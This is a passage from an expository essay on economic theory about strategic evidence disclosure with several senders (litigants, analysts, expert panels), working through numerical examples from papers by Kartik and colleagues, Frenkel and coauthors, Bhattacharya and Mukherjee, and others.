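It also compares the best equilibria. A lone Paul would hide a result of 0.7 if the judge expected him to, because her estimate after his silence would then be 0.432. Her loss in that equilibrium is 0.216. In a third equilibrium, he shows a 0.7 about 80 per cent of the time, and her loss is 0.194. Shell's arrival would help her in both cases. It hurts her only if Paul alone would have played the most forthcoming equilibrium, and before he learns his result, Paul would prefer the least forthcoming one.

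In the uniform example the harm almost disappears. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, a second plaintiff reduces the judge's average loss from 0.224 to 0.201. Both plaintiffs raise their thresholds from 0.518 to 0.531, which removes about half of one per cent of her gain. When they hide results they would previously have disclosed, her belief after silence is only about 0.1 too low, a squared error of about 0.01. In the Shell example the corresponding gap was 0.39 and occurred in 28 per cent of cases. For a judge with this kind of loss, crowding out matters when the disclosure cost is large relative to the stakes and many senders are close to indifferent. When the cost is small and the evidence is evenly spread, she should want the second plaintiff.

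### Turning down free information

Kartik and colleagues remark that the option of acquiring a limited amount of free information can hurt a decision maker, and that she may prefer to give up that option in advance.

Suppose we replace Shell with a public record that, like Shell's message, clears the company in 24 per cent of the cases where it was not at fault and is otherwise blank. Paul again hides his 0.7, and the judge's loss again rises from 0.1864 to 0.19. If Paul would believe her, she would do better to announce beforehand that she will not consult the record. But he has reason to doubt her, because once he has chosen his message, she can only gain by looking.

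The record harms the judge only if it clears Shell in between about 23 and 27 per cent of those cases. Below that range, Paul still shows 0.7 and she gains from reading the record. Above it, the record is worth more to her than what Paul withholds. She would need to know a good deal about Paul's evidence and costs before she could sensibly refuse to look at the record.

### Better tests with fewer takers

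In the 2021 paper that contains the IVP theorem, Kartik and colleagues also study a related problem, in which someone with private information about his own quality can pay for a public test. They prove that fewer people take the test when it is more informative, in both the highest and the lowest equilibrium.

Suppose a seller's product either works or does not. His private belief that it works is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the price he gets equals the buyers' belief. A test costs him 0.3. Sellers whose belief is above some cut-off take it, so when buyers see that a seller has taken the test, but not yet the result, their belief is the average for that group. This is higher than the belief of the seller at the cut-off. By IVP, he expects the test to pull the buyers' belief down towards his own, and a better test to pull it down further. The price he gets by refusing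 the test stays the same, so he stops taking the test when it improves.

| Accuracy of the test | Sellers who take it | Average spending on tests | Buyers' average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (worthless) | 100% | 0.30 | 0.250 |
| 0.90 | 66% | 0.20 | 0.105 |
| 1.00 | 40% | 0.12 | 0.126 |

Buyers here learn more, as measured by the same squared error as before, from the 0.90 test than from the perfect one, because more sellers take it. Sellers as a group prefer the perfect test because the average price is 0.5 in every case and they spend the least on testing with that test. If the buyers' information only affects how buyers and sellers divide the gains from trade, the perfect test is also better for society.

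A monopolist who sells the test has the opposite interest. At any price, a less informative test attracts more customers. In his most profitable equilibrium, he offers an uninformative test at a price of 0.5, and every seller buys it because buyers would take a refusal as a sign of the lowest quality. Lizzeri found in 1999 that a certifier might reveal nothing in a model where sellers know their quality perfectly. Kartik and colleagues show that the incentive to offer uninformative tests remains when sellers are only partly informed.

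In both models, better information makes people less willing to pay to reveal something, but for different reasons. The marginal Paul thinks the judge underrates him when he says nothing, so outside evidence raises the value of silence. A better test lowers the value of agreeing to be tested for the marginal seller, because he thinks buyers overrate him once he agrees.

The same paper also considers senders who can exaggerate at a cost. Such a sender exaggerates less when he expects good outside evidence to correct any false impression he creates. When several such senders compete, each reveals more as the others reveal more. An extra sender therefore helps the decision maker both through what he reveals and by leading the others to reveal more, as he does when hiding evidence is costly.

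### Analysts, regulators and corporate silence

Finance researchers have studied the same question about companies and outside news, often with a different mechanism. *The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2020) models a manager who can disclose for free but may have nothing to disclose. An analyst may discover and publish the same signal the manager could have. The manager's choice therefore matters only if the analyst publishes nothing, and its effect depends on how investors interpret the silence of both, not on IVP.

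How the analyst affects the manager's disclosure depends on what the analyst tends to find. If the analyst mostly finds things the manager already knows, such as the results of a drug trial, the analyst's silence suggests that the manager knows nothing. The manager's silence then looks more innocent, so he discloses less. If the analyst mostly finds things the manager does not know, as can happen with news about market conditions, the analyst's silence makes it more likely that the manager is hiding something, so the manager discloses more.

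In the uniform example with free disclosure and p = 1/2, the threshold is 0.414 without an analyst. It rises to 0.449 if an analyst discovers half of what the manager knows and nothing else, and falls to 0.366 if the analyst discovers half of what the manager does not know and nothing else. By contrast, when signals are separate and disclosure is free, outside evidence does not change the threshold.

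Frenkel and colleagues prove that more analyst coverage always brings prices closer to firms' values on average, even when managers respond by disclosing less. In the first of the two cases above, the average squared error in the price falls from 0.057 to 0.051. The managers who stop disclosing are those close to the threshold. Because disclosure is free, a firm at the threshold is worth exactly what investors pay for a firm that doesn't disclose, so investors hardly misprice the firms that stop disclosing. This argument fails when disclosure is costly, because a firm at the threshold is then worth more than investors pay for a firm that doesn't disclose.

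They again use the squared error, and they show that the bid-ask spread, a measure of the cost of trading the share, also falls on average. But when managers disclose less, the market after the change is not more informative in Blackwell's sense. By his theorem, some decision maker would prefer the market with less coverage. An investor who only needs to know whether a firm's signal is above or below 0.43 might be one, because firms just above that level used to disclose and no longer do.

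Outside news can also make hiding costly. In an extension, Frenkel and colleagues add a penalty for the manager if the analyst publishes what he did not, and the penalty grows with investors' belief that he knew. Managers then disclose more than they would without the penalty, but never everything, however severe it is. If almost every informed manager disclosed, investors would assume that a silent one had known nothing, and the penalty would shrink towards zero. More coverage makes a penalty more likely, but it can also make investors more willing to believe that the manager was uninformed, so it can either increase or reduce this kind of precautionary disclosure.

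The guarantee that another source helps when hiding is costly assumes a fixed penalty for hiding. In a 2012 model by Carlin, Davies and Iannaccone, more competition leads to less voluntary disclosure. Kartik and colleagues interpret it as a model in which a sender's penalty for hiding is smaller when others disclose more, which would counteract the complementarity between senders' disclosures.

Penalties may also affect good and bad news differently. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) studied a firm whose value changes over time and which risks a lawsuit if it fails to disclose bad news. That risk led the firm to disclose good news less often. If managers hurry to report bad news before it comes out some other way, silence already suggests that a firm is doing well, so it has less reason to pay to disclose good news.

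A regulator may even want firms not to disclose. In *Inside and Outside Information*, Quigley and Walther (2024) let a regulator design a test that reveals a firm's quality to investors, while the firm can disclose verifiable information of its own. The best tests give the firm a reason to stay silent. Quigley and Walther call this policy "public speech and private silence" and apply it to stress tests of banks. The regulator crowds out the firm's disclosure deliberately, whereas crowding out is a side effect in the model of the two litigants.

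Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, found that public information can increase voluntary disclosure, even when disclosure is costly, if investors have private information of their own. In their model, when disclosure is costly and the manager is known to be informed, the share trades below the cash flows investors should expect. The manager's payoff therefore differs from the market's expectation, unlike Paul's payoff, which equals the judge's belief.

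### When evidence has to be found first

Even with free disclosure, a second sender may add nothing if both must first pay for their evidence. Suppose Paul can buy a test for 0.08 that yields a result half the time. If he is the only sender and the judge expects him to buy the test, it is worth 0.086 to him on average, so he buys it. If the judge also expects Ray to buy one, Paul's test is worth only 0.076 to him, less than its price, so there is no equilibrium in which both buy. There is an equilibrium in which only one of them buys, and the judge then learns exactly what she would have learned if he were the only sender.

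When disclosure is free or hiding is costly, another sender is guaranteed to help the decision maker only if the senders already have their evidence. If they still have to gather it, the discouragement that Kartik, Lee and Suen found in 2017 applies whatever the sign of the message cost.

Dewatripont and Tirole's case for rival advocates does not settle whether a judge who already hears one biased party should admit another, because they compared two advocates with one unbiased investigator. Her gain from admitting a second party depends on whether he brings evidence of his own or only takes over part of the first party's search.

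## How far the result depends on its assumptions

Paul and Ray are two senders who move at the same time, whose tests have a fixed quality and whose wishes everyone knows. Kartik and colleagues relax each of these conditions in turn, and disclosures remain substitutes when disclosing is costly and complements when hiding is. The result is much more sensitive to the assumption that payoffs are linear in the judge's belief. (It also needs separate evidence, as IVP does.)

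### More senders, and senders who take turns

Suppose a third plaintiff, Tom, joins Paul and Ray. Any message from Tom multiplies Paul's and the judge's odds that Shell is at fault by the same likelihood ratio. If Paul was more confident of Shell's fault than the judge before Tom's message, he still is afterwards. He therefore expects Ray's message to move the judge's belief towards his own after every message Tom might send, and so on average too. The same argument applies to any number of senders, taken two at a time.

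In the uniform example, adding a third plaintiff, Tom, raises the common threshold from 0.531 to 0.546 when disclosing costs 0.1, and lowers it from 0.306 to 0.293 when hiding costs 0.1. The threshold does not always rise when disclosing is costly, because Tom discourages both Ray and Paul from disclosing, and Ray's reduced disclosure gives Paul a reason to disclose more. Kartik and colleagues therefore find that once there are at least two senders, adding another can raise or lower an individual threshold.

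When Paul reports first, in public, and Ray second, a better-informed Ray still makes Paul disclose less if disclosing is costly and more if hiding is costly. Paul can work out which results Ray will show if Paul stays silent, so Ray's message is still a test whose accuracy Paul knows.

Ray faces the same problem as a lone sender, except that the judge starts from the belief she holds after Paul's message. If neither disclosure nor silence has a net cost, this doesn't change which results Ray shows. The judge's starting odds multiply both the value of silence and the value of disclosure, so he still shows any result with a likelihood ratio above 0.707. His threshold changes only if we measure it as a belief that accounts for Paul's message. For example, after Paul has shown a result of 0.8, Ray's marginal result would leave the judge with a belief of 0.739 instead of 0.414.

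The order in which senders move matters more when disclosure is costly. If disclosing costs 0.1 and Paul has shown nothing, Ray shows results above 0.523. If Paul has shown a result of 0.95, the judge's belief cannot be lower than 0.93 after Ray shows nothing. Even conclusive proof would then gain Ray at most 0.07, which is less than the cost, so he shows nothing. If they moved at the same time, Ray might bear the cost of proving what Paul's result nearly proves on its own. Whether the judge learns more when senders take turns or when they move together depends on the case.

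### Better tests instead of more tests

So far Ray has become a better source by having a result more often, but he could also become one by hiring a better laboratory. Kartik and colleagues model this as a change that moves results away from the prior in both directions, so that fewer are close to 1/2. The earlier conclusions still hold if the better laboratory makes the judge think worse of Ray's silence, because Ray then discloses more.

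With a concealment cost, it always does. Ray hides only results that are worse than the judge's belief after his silence, and a better laboratory produces more such results and makes them worse on average.

With a disclosure cost, Ray also hides some results that are better than the judge's belief after silence, because showing them would gain him less than it costs. These results raise the average of what he hides, and a better test can produce more of them. Suppose Ray is the only sender, the judge knows he has a result, and showing it costs 0.33. His private belief is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. In his most forthcoming equilibrium he hides only the 0.1, since silence is worth 0.1 to him and showing a 0.5 is worth 0.5 − 0.33 = 0.17.

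A better test now turns half of the 0.5 results into 0.4 and half into 0.6. Showing a 0.4 would be worth only 0.07 to Ray, so he hides it. The judge's belief after silence rises from 0.1 to 0.25. Her average squared error rises from 0.170 to 0.176, so she learns less from Ray than she did with the original test.

Kartik and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, for any two results below the prior, better evidence makes the higher one rarer relative to the lower one. A test with normally distributed errors satisfies this condition. The condition is unnecessary if the sender's threshold is above the prior, as Ray's is in the uniform example when disclosing costs 0.1.

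### Senders whose bias is unknown

An expert may turn up with a test result without the judge knowing which side he favours. Suppose he is biased upward with some known probability and downward otherwise. The judge then has a single nondisclosure belief, N, for both types. The upward-biased type is indifferent at a private belief s₁ and the downward-biased type at s₂, where

s₁ − c = N and −s₂ − c = −N.

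The thresholds are s₁ = N + c and s₂ = N − c, so they are 2c apart. With a disclosure cost, neither type discloses a result between them. A concealment cost reverses the order of the thresholds, so both types disclose a result between them.

If the two biases are equally likely and the expert's results follow the uniform example, N equals 1/2 by symmetry. When disclosing costs 0.1, the upward-biased type shows results above 0.6 and the downward-biased type shows results below 0.4. When hiding costs 0.1, the upward-biased type shows results above 0.4 and the downward-biased type shows results below 0.6. If the cost is zero, the two thresholds are equal, as they were for the companies facing the town council.

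Other evidence changes how much both types disclose in the same direction, even though they expect it to move the judge's belief in opposite directions. When disclosing is costly, the marginal upward-biased expert expects further evidence after silence to raise the judge's belief from 0.5 towards 0.6, and the marginal downward-biased expert expects it to lower her belief towards 0.4. Each wants the change he expects, so silence becomes more attractive to both. If the judge will also see an independent public test with an accuracy of 0.90, the disclosure thresholds move from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.778 and 0.222. When concealing is costly, each type expects further evidence after silence to move the judge's belief against his bias, so both disclose more.

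### Payoffs that are not linear

When the cost is zero, the result requires only that Paul always strictly prefers the judge to hold a higher belief. He then still sends whichever message gives her the higher belief before she considers Ray's message, so the shape of his payoff doesn't otherwise matter.

The shape of Paul's payoff matters once the cost isn't zero, because he must then weigh the difference between disclosing and staying silent against that cost. If his payoff is linear in the judge's final belief, he cares only about the average of that belief, but if it is curved, he also cares about how widely the belief is spread. Ray's evidence spreads the belief out whether or not Paul discloses, so with a curved payoff it affects the value of disclosing as well as the value of silence.

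For example, suppose Paul's private belief is 0.5 and the judge's belief after he stays silent is 0.4, as can happen when disclosing is costly. The table shows Paul's gain from disclosing, before subtracting the cost, when the judge has no other evidence and when she will also see a test with an accuracy of 0.90. Each payoff has its own units, so gains can be compared only within a row.

| Payoff from a final belief β | Gain with no other evidence | Gain with the test |
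|---|---|---|
| β | 0.100 | 0.037 |
| √β | 0.075 | 0.038 |
| log of the odds | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| odds, β/(1 − β) | 0.333 | 1.519 |
| −1/β | 0.500 | 2.278 |

In the first two rows, the test makes disclosure less worthwhile, so Paul discloses less and the test acts as a substitute for his evidence. In the third row, the test has no effect on disclosure, because any test shifts the log odds by the same amount whether or not Paul has disclosed. In the last two rows, the test makes Paul more willing to disclose, so the test and his evidence are complements.

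Suppose a plaintiff's payoff is −1/β, where β is the judge's belief. He loses 5 if her belief falls from 0.2 to 0.1, but gains only 0.14 if it rises from 0.8 to 0.9. IVP still holds, and he expects the test to raise her belief after his silence from 0.4 to 0.463 on average. But a negative result would leave her belief at 0.069 if he had stayed silent and at 0.1 if he had disclosed. Avoiding the lower belief matters more to him than the higher average, so he will bear the cost of disclosure.

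Kartik and colleagues prove general results for upward-biased senders whose payoff is a power of the judge's belief. If the exponent is between 0 and 1, disclosures are substitutes under any disclosure cost, as in the linear case. They are complements under a concealment cost if that cost is small enough. When the payoff is the square root of the belief, the cost is small enough if the judge's odds after silence are less than three times the marginal sender's odds.

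With a negative exponent (and a minus sign in front, so that the sender still wants a higher belief), disclosures are instead substitutes when hiding is costly. When disclosing is costly, they are complements if the exponent is −1 or lower, but there is no general result for exponents between −1 and 0. The theory therefore still holds under moderate risk aversion, such as √β describes, but a sender who is desperate to keep the receiver from becoming nearly certain against him behaves in the opposite way.

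### Verdicts and standards of proof

Many real payoffs are further from linear than any of these. In his lecture *Some Questions of Proof and Probability*, Leggatt (2023), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, describes how English judges increasingly state the civil standard of proof as a probability above 50 per cent. The criminal standard is higher because convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), a House of Lords child protection case, Lord Hoffmann described a binary system "in which the only values are 0 and 1". Under the civil standard, a judge treats a fact as having happened if they think it 51 per cent likely and as not having happened if they think it 49 per cent likely.

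Suppose Paul wins everything if the judge's final belief is above 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Let his private belief be 0.6 and her belief after his silence be 0.4. If she has no other evidence, he wins by disclosing. If she will also see the result of a test with an accuracy of 0.90, that result decides the case whatever Paul does, so he has no reason to bear the cost of disclosing. This loss of influence plays no part in the linear model.

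The same test can also lead Paul to disclose when he otherwise would not. Suppose his private belief is 0.95 and the judge's belief after his silence is 0.6. Without other evidence, he wins even if he stays silent, so he does not disclose. If the test follows, a negative test result would lower her belief to 0.143 if he had been silent, but only to 0.679 if he had disclosed. He puts the chance of a negative result at 0.14, so he is now willing to disclose at a cost of up to 0.14 of the value of the case. Under a fixed standard of proof, then, we cannot tell from the disclosure cost alone whether other evidence discourages or encourages Paul's disclosure.

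The result for zero cost doesn't cover this payoff either, because a plaintiff who wins with either message no longer strictly prefers a higher belief.

This is a problem for the example of the two litigants, because whether Shell was at fault is a question about the past. The linear payoff fits other questions that courts decide. Leggatt notes that courts regularly reduce compensation to reflect their estimate of the chance that something will happen, or would have happened, such as the remarriage of a divorced spouse. A payoff may also be close to linear if the sender doesn't know how much proof the judge or jury will want. If every standard between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely to him, his chance of winning would be exactly β. But if he knows that the standard is close to 0.5, the steep part of the payoff remains.

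### Exaggerating instead of hiding

In their 2019 working paper, Kartik and colleagues also studied a sender who always has evidence and may report any private belief between 0 and 1. His cost rises with the distance between his report and the truth, for example as the square of that distance. The judge sees his report and some outside evidence, and he wants her final belief to be as high as possible.

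When reports can go above 1, as in the 2021 version, every sender exaggerates. The judge isn't fooled, because senders with higher private beliefs send higher reports, so she can infer the belief from the report. Senders still exaggerate because the judge would think a sender who reported truthfully had a weaker case. In equilibrium, the extra cost of a slightly higher report equals the benefit of appearing to have slightly stronger evidence.

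Outside evidence reduces this benefit. If it closes a fraction k of any small gap between the judge's belief and the sender's, the sender expects to keep only a fraction 1 − k of what he gains by deceiving her. With the squared cost, a sender whose private belief is 0.5 reports 0.92 if the judge has no other evidence. If she will also see a test with 0.90 accuracy, he reports 0.70, and his cost falls from 0.177 to 0.040. She correctly infers his belief of 0.5 in both cases, so only the sender benefits from exaggerating less in this version.

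When reports cannot exceed 1, senders above some cut-off all report 1, and the judge can't tell them apart. Better outside evidence raises the cut-off, so more senders reveal what they know. If that evidence is another sender's report, the two senders' disclosures are strategic complements: each reveals more when the other does, whether they want the same thing or opposite things. Kartik and colleagues add that raising one sender's cost of lying makes all senders reveal more.

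When senders can withhold evidence, the result can take either sign, because silence can make the marginal sender look worse or better than his evidence would. An upward-biased sender who exaggerates a little more is always trying to make the judge think better of his case than he does himself. He therefore expects other people's evidence to hurt him, as does a sender who pays a penalty to hide a bad result. Silence also leaves the judge and the sender in actual disagreement. When the judge can decode a sender's exaggeration, they do not end up disagreeing, but he is deterred from exaggerating more by the disagreement that would cause.

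This result also depends on linear payoffs. In the 2019 paper, a sender who cares about the odds exaggerates more when the outside evidence is better, while one who cares about the log odds exaggerates by the same amount regardless of how good that evidence is. The number of possible states matters too. With three, a test that reveals only whether the middle state is true can make exaggeration more rewarding, because IVP fails for that test.

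Competition between senders who can lie works differently when the decision maker has only two options, as in *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021). The two senders in that model have opposed interests, know the same facts and can misreport them at a cost. In the equilibria that Vaccari considers plausible, each sender tells the truth with some probability in almost every state and otherwise misreports. The decision maker learns the state for certain only some of the time, most often when it is extreme. A sender's pattern of lying depends directly on his opponent's costs and stakes, and only indirectly on his own.

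Vaccari's model does not isolate the effect of lying on the complementarity, because its senders also share their information and face a choice between two options. It does bear on Shin's finding that an arbitrator does better by hearing two opposing parties than by investigating alone. Shin suspected that this finding depended on evidence nobody could fake, and Vaccari confirmed this by showing that the arbitrator's own investigation can be the better procedure once the parties can misreport.

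## Senders who hold the same evidence

So far each sender has had evidence of his own. Now suppose there is only one laboratory report on the Norco unit, and each party may or may not have a copy. Kartik and colleagues note that most earlier models of several senders assume shared evidence of this kind. Under that assumption, one sender affects another even when showing or hiding the report costs nothing.

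### Opposed parties who both know the facts

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. If the judge is sophisticated and knows what a party wants, she may not need a second party, because she can assume the worst when the first stays silent, which pushes it to disclose. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough, though it is when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

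The argument assumes that each party knows all the facts and can prove them. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition is that, in each state, some sender wants that state to be known. Suppose Paul and Shell both have the report, and a naive judge starts with a belief of 0.5 and learns nothing from silence. Paul shows the report if it supports a belief above 0.5, and Shell shows it if it supports a belief below 0.5. Both withhold it only if it would leave her at 0.5 anyway, so she doesn't have to be sceptical or even know which party wants what. If Shell were replaced by Ray, who wants the same as Paul, both men would hide every report that supports a belief below 0.5, and she would never suspect it.

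In 1995 Lipman and Seppi found that opposed parties need to be able to prove surprisingly little. For example, Paul may be unable to prove what the report says, while Shell can disprove any exaggeration. The judge can then believe Paul unless Shell refutes him, in which case the judge assumes the worst about Paul's case. Paul gains nothing by exaggerating and has no reason to understate his case.

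Both arguments hold only if the party who would benefit from revealing a fact has the evidence for it. If Paul might not have a copy of a report in his favour, the report can stay hidden.

### What silence means when there is only one report

Suppose each party has a copy of the report with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The rest of the uniform example is unchanged, and there is no cost for now. If anyone shows the report, the judge's belief equals s, and the other party's message adds nothing. Her only other possible belief is the one she holds when nobody speaks.

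As allies, Paul and Ray both show reports above that belief. The judge hears nothing if neither man has a copy or if the report is below their common threshold. At least one of them has a copy with probability p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, or 3/4, so the judge is in the same position as if she faced a single plaintiff with that chance of having one. She is more suspicious of silence than she would be with Paul alone, so the threshold falls from 0.414 to 0.333 and each ally discloses more than he would alone.

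With Paul and Shell the opposite happens. Call the judge's belief when nobody speaks y. Paul shows reports above y and Shell shows reports below it, so for every report there is exactly one party who would show it, and that party has it half the time. Silence is therefore equally likely whatever the report says, and y stays at the prior, 0.5. Paul's threshold rises from 0.414 to 0.5, and Shell's falls from 0.586 to 0.5. Both disclose less than they would alone. (The naive judge who ignores silence happens to be right in this case.)

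If one party is more likely than the other to have the report, the judge does learn something from silence, but Kartik and colleagues prove that both parties still disclose less than they would alone. When Paul is the only sender and stays silent, the judge suspects him of hiding a bad report. When Shell is also a sender and both stay silent, she must consider that Shell may be hiding a report that would have helped Paul. Silence therefore hurts Paul's case less than it would if he were the only sender, and the same reasoning applies to Shell.

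IVP cannot give these results, because Paul and the judge no longer agree on what Ray might show. Suppose Paul and Ray both used the lone sender's threshold of 0.414, and Paul hides a report of exactly 0.414. After his silence, the judge also believes 0.414, so she and Paul agree about Shell's fault. With separate evidence, both would expect Ray's message to leave her belief unchanged on average. With a shared report, only the judge expects that. She thinks there is a 21 per cent chance that Ray will show a report, which would average 0.707, and that otherwise her belief will fall to 0.338. Paul knows that Ray can show nothing better than the same 0.414. He expects Ray to show it half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 0.376. This is less than the 0.414 Paul gets by showing the report himself, so he shows it.

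### Choosing a panel

Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2013), in *Strategic information revelation when experts compete to influence*, showed that the best panel for a decision maker may consist of experts who want the same thing rather than opposing things. They also found that she always prefers experts with extreme aims to moderate ones, and that a better-informed expert is not necessarily better for her.

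The uniform example has the first of these features. The judge's loss is the average squared gap between her belief and s, the belief the report supports. It is 0.083 if she hears from nobody, 0.057 with Paul alone, 0.042 with Paul and Shell, and 0.037 with Paul and Ray. Paul and Shell, who are opposed, work like one unbiased expert who has the report half the time and always shows it. Paul and Ray, who are allied, work like one biased expert who has it three quarters of the time but hides some results. In this example, the allied pair's greater chance of having the report matters more than the opposed pair's lack of bias.

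This holds in the uniform example whatever each sender's chance of having the report. Let A and B be the probabilities that the two senders do not have it, and write u = 1/√A and v = 1/√B. Working out the equilibrium belief after silence gives a loss of

- 1 / [3(u + v)²] with opponents,
- 1 / [3(1 + uv)²] with allies.

The allied pair does better because 1 + uv exceeds u + v by (u − 1)(v − 1), which is positive.

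Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee (2017) extended the comparison in *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games*. If the experts' chances of being informed are independent, allies are best whenever the distribution of the unknown is log-concave, as the uniform and normal distributions are, and the decision maker's loss does not grow too fast with the size of her error. Squared error satisfies the second condition. When either condition fails, opponents can be better. In one of the paper's examples, the loss grows exponentially with the squared error, and opponents do slightly better, with a loss of 1.06 against 1.07 for allies. In another, three quarters of the probability is spread over a narrow band in the middle. The allies' bias then matters more, because the decision maker's belief after silence hardly moves from the centre and the allies hide nearly half of all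 results.

The second ally is also useful only when he has the report and the first does not, which seldom happens if both draw on the same files. In the uniform example, the chance that neither ally has the report is 25 per cent when their chances are independent. If it rises above about 30 per cent while each still has the report half the time, opponents become the better choice. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that there is always such a cut-off, and conclude that a decision maker should generally not seek experts who differ both in what they want and in where they get their information.

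That advice takes the experts' information as given. If experts had to pay for it, each ally could leave the search to the other. Opponents disclose different results, so neither could rely on the other to search. Bhattacharya and colleagues mention this as an advantage of opposed panels that their model leaves out.

### Two parties or one investigator

In Shin's model, an arbitrator does better by hearing two opposed parties than by investigating for himself, partly because there are increasing returns to a party's information. Shin found no such returns to the arbitrator's own information.

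In the uniform example, an arbitrator who finds the report himself with probability 1/2 has a loss of 0.042, the same as when Paul and Shell each have it with probability 1/2. If Paul's probability is 0.8 and Shell's is 0.2, the average is still 1/2, but the loss falls to 0.030. The arbitrator now takes silence mainly as a sign that Paul is hiding something, so his estimate is only 1/3 when nobody speaks. Paul therefore has to show a wide range of reports, and he usually has them. The arbitrator gains from the difference between the parties because he can put the burden of proof on the one who is likelier to be informed, provided he knows which one that is.

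The increasing returns are easiest to see with Paul alone. Raising his chance of having the report from 0 to 1/2 reduces the loss by 0.026, and raising it from 1/2 to 1 reduces it by another 0.057. If an arbitrator investigates instead, raising the chance of finding the report reduces the loss by 0.042 in each of those steps.

### Can an opponent do harm when disclosure is free?

According to Kartik and colleagues, Bhattacharya and Mukherjee found that adding a sender can hurt the decision maker only if senders' preferences are not monotone, as when a sender wants a middling decision. Kartik and colleagues object that one of Bhattacharya and Mukherjee's welfare conclusions can reverse for decision makers with other preferences. They argue that because opposed senders each disclose less than they would alone, the pair is not more informative in Blackwell's sense than either sender alone, so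 some decision maker would rather hear just one.

That seems too broad to me. When Paul and Shell are equally likely to have the report, every result that Paul would show if he were the only party still reaches the judge just as often, from him or from Shell. She can ignore whatever else Shell shows, so adding Shell cannot hurt her.

The objection is stronger when their chances differ. If Paul's chance is 0.8 and Shell's is 0.2, Paul alone would show reports above 0.309, but with Shell present he shows only those above 0.333. Results between these thresholds reach the judge 80 per cent of the time when Paul is alone and 20 per cent of the time when Shell is present. Someone who needed to know whether the result lay in that range would prefer to hear Paul alone.

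A judge who has to decide only whether Shell was at fault does at least as well with both parties as with Paul alone. If ruling against Shell gains her 0.68 when it was at fault and loses her 0.32 when it was not, she rules against it when her belief that it was at fault is above 0.32. Her average gain is 0.185 with Paul alone. It rises to 0.190 with both parties, because she then rules against Shell unless it shows her a report below 0.32. She also does at least as well with both parties at every other cut-off, and any decision about fault can be built up from yes-or-no choices of this kind. So the reversal applies only to decision makers who care about the details of the evidence, as they might in Bhattacharya and Mukherjee's model, where the unknown is itself a point on a scale.

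### Asking together or in turn

Hu and Sobel (2018), in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, studied whether a decision maker should ask the senders all at once or one after another. In their model, each sender can reveal as much as he likes at no cost, and only the most revealing disclosure counts.

If the senders move at the same time, full disclosure is always an equilibrium, because nobody can take back what another has revealed. But this gives little reason to expect full disclosure, since Paul and Ray might both prefer to reveal nothing and still reveal everything, each only because the other does. Hu and Sobel therefore repeatedly remove every strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. When no sender is indifferent between two outcomes, only the senders' favourite equilibrium survives, which is also the least informative.

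Asking the senders in turn can produce even less disclosure. In one example there are five levels of disclosure, and level 5 reveals everything. From best to worst, the first sender ranks them 2, 4, 1, 5, 3, and the second ranks them 1, 3, 2, 5, 4. If they disclose simultaneously, full disclosure is the only stable outcome, because at every lower level one sender wants to move up a level. The first sender wants to move from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, and the second wants to move from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5.

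If the first sender speaks before the second, disclosure stops at level 1. The first sender would prefer level 2, but he foresees that the second would respond with level 3, which he likes least. In the reverse order, disclosure stops at level 2. The decision maker can still get full disclosure by asking the first sender, then the second, then the first again, provided she promises to stop if the second discloses level 3. Hu and Sobel prove that, without ties, some plan of this kind always matches the outcome of asking the senders together, and that no plan does better than that outcome. But the decision maker has to know the senders' preferences in detail and keep her promise to stop.

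### Refusing to hear one party

Disclosure costs give the judge a reason to hear fewer people. *Strategic communication with reporting costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2019) models two opposed parties, Shell and Paul, who always know the truth, a number between 0 and 1, and must each pay to report it. If the judge chooses y when nobody reports, Shell reports the truth only if it is below y by more than Shell's cost, and Paul reports it only if it is above y by more than his. Otherwise, neither reports.

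With costs of 0.1 each, this silent range is 0.2 wide. If every number is equally likely, Paul alone leaves a silent range of the same width, from 0 to 0.2. Hearing from Shell as well then adds nothing and at most moves the range.

Moving the silent range matters when some numbers are more likely than others. Emons and Fluet consider a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution in which the number falls between 0.3 and 0.7 more than 90% of the time. If both parties may speak and each pays 0.05 to do so, they stay silent between 0.45 and 0.55, where the number is most likely to be. If the judge bars Paul, Shell reports everything below about 0.63 and stays silent above that. This silent range is wider but covers less likely numbers, and the average squared error falls from 0.00028 to 0.00020. At a cost of 0.1, the effect of the wider range is larger than the effect of moving it, and barring Paul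 raises the error from 0.0019 to 0.0030.

In the first of these cases, barring a party helps the judge only a little, since she makes little error either way. She would gain more if she could commit to a decision in advance. If she promised to choose 1 whenever nobody reports, Shell would report everything below 0.95, and her error would almost vanish. She would have to keep that promise even though she knew 1 was too high. Bhattacharya and Mukherjee showed that such a promise does not help her when disclosure is free.

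Making a party better informed can also increase the judge's error here. In another of Emons and Fluet's examples, all numbers are equally likely, Shell always knows the truth and pays 0.2 to report it, and Paul pays nothing but may be uninformed. The more likely Paul is to know the truth, the more his silence counts against him. Shell then has less reason to pay for a report, and the judge's error rises with Paul's probability of being informed, up to 94 per cent. The judge does better to bar Paul unless he is informed in at least about 98 per cent of cases.

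### Costs when either party may lack the report

The remaining cases combine a message cost with doubt about who has the shared report. Paul's message makes a difference only if the other sender does not show the same report. Let q be the probability, at Paul's threshold t, that the other sender shows it, and let N now stand for the judge's belief when nobody speaks. Disclosing raises her belief from N to t with probability 1 − q, but Paul incurs the cost in any case, so he is indifferent when

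t − N = c / (1 − q).

This condition resembles the one for separate evidence, where the cost was divided by 1 − k. But a second sender with the same report also changes N, and the two effects can work in opposite directions.

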